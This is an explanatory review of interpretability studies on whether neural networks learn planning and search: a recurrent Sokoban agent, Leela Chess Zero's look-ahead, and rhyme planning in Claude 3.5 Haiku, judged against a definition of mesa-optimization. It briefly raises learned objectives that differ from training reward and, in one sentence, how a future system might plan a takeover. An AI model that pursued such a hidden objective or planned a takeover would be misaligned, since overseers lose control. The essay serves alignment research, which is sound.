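Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in 2019. The network carries a memory from one move to the next. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, so the memory has the same layout as the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. Its designers built in this repetition but did not build in search or a model of what a push does. In training, the network gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting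 a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters and distinguished having a plan from running a search. A plan is a sequence of actions an agent intends to take, while a search algorithm considers many plans, evaluates them by predicted outcomes and picks the best. Only the search comes close to the 2019 definition, since a heuristic could produce a single plan without comparing it with any others.

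### Extra time to think

The researchers gave the network more time by making the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network kept running. Six extra steps let it solve another 4.7 percent of levels, and the benefit shrank slightly as more steps were added, up to 16. Extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. The agent solved some levels only when it had the six extra steps. Without them, it put its first box on a target in those levels about four steps too early on average, so the extra time seems to have kept it from taking a shortcut.

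The agent also gave itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and making the agent wait for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, at least the next 30 moves matched those the agent had made after the circle in at least 60 percent of cases.

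Extra time would help a search, but it would also help a heuristic that needs several rounds to pass information across the board. The benefit didn't correlate with the number of positions an A* search had to examine to solve the level. Taufeeque and colleagues thought the behavior strongly suggested search, but they couldn't rule out a heuristic with many steps.

### Reading the plan and changing it

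Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside the network by training two kinds of probe on its activations. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also predict that this will never happen. Each probe uses only the network's activations for that square.

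These probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, which suggests that the network had computed the future moves itself. The 2024 team trained similar probes on its own network, and they reached F1 scores of 86.4 percent for box directions and 72.3 percent for agent directions. The F1 score penalizes both missed and false predictions. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

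A probe can pick up information that a network doesn't use, so both teams also edited the activations to see whether the agent's behavior changed. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest edit that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level α:

h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) max(0, α − h·p)

Here h is the list of activations, p is the list of the probe's weights, and h·p is the probe's score before the edit. With the box-direction probe, the agent followed the edited plan 43.7 percent of the time. The figure rose to 77.8 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Some directions fail because pushing the box that way would obviously make the level unsolvable, and the agent does not do it even after the edit.

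Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They edited the agent's activations to erase the short route from its plan and point toward the long one, then checked whether the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained probes.

| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
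| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The 2024 edits to the agent's route worked only 7.1 percent of the time, so the two teams seem to disagree about the route, probably because they used different levels. In ordinary play, the plan for the boxes mostly determines where the agent walks, and the agent's own route matters mainly when it isn't pushing anything. The levels Bush and colleagues built for this test isolated that situation.

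These experiments establish that the network has a plan and acts on it, but they provide much less evidence about whether it compares plans. Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. Their evidence of evaluation was mainly examples in which the network first planned an appealing route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. They also found that the plans became more accurate during extra thinking time. The 2024 team saw similar revisions but could not find two plans in the network at once, or anything like a value used to choose between them. It concluded that its probes gave "very little evidence in favor of search, but conclusive evidence for a causal plan".

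### Plans that grow from both ends

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the 2024 network stores and builds its plans. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, in effect a map of the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and called 59 of them path channels. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means the agent will push a box to the right when the box is on that square. For a route two squares down and then two right, the network activates a "down" channel on the first two squares and a "right" channel on the next two.

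When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 10.5 percent when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 percent when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. Directly editing the box and agent channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 88.1 percent of cases, so researchers can read and change the plan without a probe.

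The network builds a plan with kernels, small sets of weights that it applies the same way at every square. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels beside them. Others extend an active path one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two halves meet. The kernels that continue a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight.

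Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase it, which lets another path grow. In one level, a path growing backward from the target passed a junction, turned and hit a wall. The negative values spread back toward the junction, and the network tried the other branch. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the plan ran through the wall. They repeated this test on levels where a negative value seemed to have weakened a path. Making the value positive saved the path in 85.1 percent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 percent in the channels for moves about to happen.

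When two paths compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the stronger one wins. The researchers showed this in a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at first, but one was slightly stronger and soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network therefore holds two plans at once and has a mechanism that selects one, which is the evidence the 2024 paper lacked.

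The team found path channels and similar kernels in four more networks of the same design, trained separately. All of this evidence comes from one game and one architecture. Adrià Garriga-Alonso also co-wrote all three Sokoban papers, so the results aren't fully independent.

### What the network scores

Taufeeque and colleagues likened the strength of a path to a Q function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation. Targets add positive values and obstacles add negative ones. These values spread along each path, and the network selects the strongest one.

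The strength of a path doesn't reflect its length, although the training reward does. A 13-square route earns 0.6 points less than a 7-square route, because each extra step subtracts 0.1. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because its two halves meet sooner. If each end grows by one square per round, the halves of a 7-square path meet after four rounds, while those of a 13-square path meet after seven.

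To separate length from speed, the researchers started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the 13-square route, because a long straight stretch made that path stronger when it reached the target. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short route. Its usual preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of how paths grow.

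The 2025 paper concludes that mesa-optimizers that act as agents do exist, citing the network's planning process and a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the training reward. There is good evidence that the network has competing options, and its moves clearly depend on which one is selected. The evidence for an objective is weaker. Path strength is a score, but the rule that sets it is spread over the same kernels that build the paths and keep them out of walls. The selection mechanism also has built-in biases toward some directions, which serve no apparent goal.

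A skeptic could describe the process as a race in which paths grow, the first to connect suppresses the others, and nothing evaluates a finished plan. The experiment with the wall doesn't rule this out, because it changed what the network treated as possible rather than what it treated as good.

The network does have a critic, as the CoinRun agent did, but here too the critic's estimate of future reward doesn't select the moves. The 2024 probes could reconstruct that estimate almost perfectly from activations averaged over the whole board, probably because the average indicates how many squares the agent will step on. The researchers looked for values attached to individual plans and found none.

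The method also has limits that a textbook search wouldn't have. On larger boards, paths fade before their ends meet, whereas a standard search would just take longer. The network could solve a zigzag level up to 15 squares wide, and multiplying some of its weights by 1.2 extended this to 25. The team also couldn't explain why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network follows, or what makes it switch from one box to another partway through.

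### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network has about 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and unlike the Sokoban network, it runs each layer only once per move. It keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board.

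The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, each with one winning line of play. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's second. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the changed position.

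Doing this at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the squares already involved in the first move or the changed piece, the largest effect at any other square averaged 0.55.

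Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a unit that moves information between squares) that often connects the third move's square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such connections per position. Setting this one to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to about 18 percent. A probe predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

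The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose its current one. Jenner and colleagues called this "look-ahead". They reserved "search" for comparing several lines of play, and had not tested whether the network does that.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The evidence weakens for later moves, and the seventh appears to be near the limit. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles to see how Leela handles alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led Leela to choose the other, which Cruz took as evidence that it considers both.

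This makes it likely that the network has more than one candidate, but it doesn't show that the network compares them on a common scale. If separate heuristics recommended two moves, disrupting the evidence for one would also make the network favor the other.

### When the look-ahead doesn't decide the move

In some chess puzzles, an intermediate layer of Leela favors the correct move but the final output does not. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of these puzzles using the logit lens, a technique that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. They called them "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 that met much the same criteria as the puzzles Jenner and colleagues had used.

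They first checked whether the look-ahead had failed by repeating the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The pattern was the same, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on puzzles that Leela solved. The look-ahead results therefore replicated, but the look-ahead didn't determine the move.

The winning move in a forgotten puzzle usually involves sacrificing a piece, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They tested this by shifting the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led it to solve 519 that it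 had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

Two further results make it less convincing to defend the search account by saying that the network has an objective other than solving puzzles, such as avoiding risk. Leela has a second output that estimates its chance of winning from a given position. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the tree search that supplies the network's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move. A late heuristic that usually helps but sometimes doesn't explains these results better than a single objective does.

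Researchers could therefore identify Leela's look-ahead correctly and still predict the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on one network but also found forgotten puzzles in several other versions of Leela.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends with it. This is evidence of planning in a network trained on text rather than on a game. By the 2024 distinction, it would be evidence of search only if the model also scored several possible endings and chose among them by score.

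Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out that the Anthropic explanations come from changing activations on particular prompts and apply only to those prompts, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input. The Sokoban kernels work the same way in every level, but researchers don't have a comparable account of how a language model plans a line of verse.

### How the 2023 predictions fared

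*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that networks that solve mazes or play chess would learn mixed heuristics rather than "clean" algorithms, which apply the same simple step over and over. It predicted the same for small networks trained on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and expected them not to rediscover a standard solution that builds up the answer from smaller weight limits. It also predicted that GPT-3 would use different internal circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although the same search algorithm could play both games.

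The chess results mostly fit the post's expectation of heuristics that only approximate a search. Leela's look-ahead depends on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found is most important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and Cruz found that other heads were important in other kinds of puzzle. For some kinds, no single head mattered much. Sandmann and colleagues found that the preferred move changes from layer to layer in a way that resembles a series of heuristics, such as capturing a piece in the early layers and giving check later. But Leela does more than recognize familiar patterns, since it represents particular future moves and uses them.

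The Sokoban network fits the post's arguments less well. It applies the same kernels repeatedly, extends paths from both ends and backs out of dead ends, all of which a programmer would recognize from standard search algorithms. This doesn't strictly refute the post, because the network is recurrent by design and the post said its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. The network's algorithm also has quirks that no programmer would write, such as sensitivity to irrelevant details.

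Other evidence is mixed. Brinkmann and colleagues, cited by Jenner and colleagues, identified an interpretable reasoning algorithm in a small transformer trained to find paths through trees. Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. None of these experiments tests the predictions about the knapsack problem or GPT-3.

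Architecture seems to explain much of the pattern. A network that can repeat a step learned something close to a textbook search, while one that runs each layer once learned a more specialized form of look-ahead. But these networks also differ in their games, sizes and training, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also warned against drawing conclusions about large models from small ones. It said that studying toy chess networks to learn how a future system would plan a takeover is like studying how babies plan hand movements to learn how adults plan.

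### The definition, clause by clause

| Requirement | Sokoban network | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| The network does the work itself | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| It has several options | Confirmed | Likely |
| It evaluates them on a common scale | Arguable, through path strength | Not shown |
| It explicitly represents the objective | Not shown on a strict reading | Not shown |
| Its output depends on the process | Confirmed | Often, but later layers can override it |

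"Internally" is the clause with the clearest support. Both networks work out future moves in their own activations, without help from a search program.

Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer, make this clause harder to apply. Suppose a model writes down three routes, adds up their lengths and recommends the shortest. The comparison happens partly in the text, outside any single pass through the network, so the search is internal only if "the system" includes the text the model writes and reads back. This reading seems closer to the purpose of the clause, since the trained model, unlike the bottle cap, generates and compares the options itself. Sandmann and colleagues mention the idea that a reasoning model guides a search through possible chains of thought. A written comparison should be easier to inspect than activations, but the model may not base its answer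 on it. The forgotten puzzles show that a network can compute a good answer and give another, so researchers would have to change the written comparison and see whether the answer changes too.

There is evidence of search in the Sokoban network, which represents competing paths at the same time until one prevails. This might not count under a stricter definition that requires a search to build complete plans before scoring them, because the network scores fragments of plans as it builds them. In the chess network Leela, researchers have confirmed look-ahead, but not that the network compares options by a common standard.

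Nobody has confirmed an explicitly represented objective in either the network that performs in-context gradient descent or the one that plays Sokoban. The first comes closer, because researchers can write down the loss it reduces, but that loss concerns only a prediction. In the Sokoban network, interventions have redirected plans, removed the competition between paths and made the network treat a wall as passable. None of them has located the network's goal and replaced it, so it is still unknown whether the network has a goal separate from its way of making plans.
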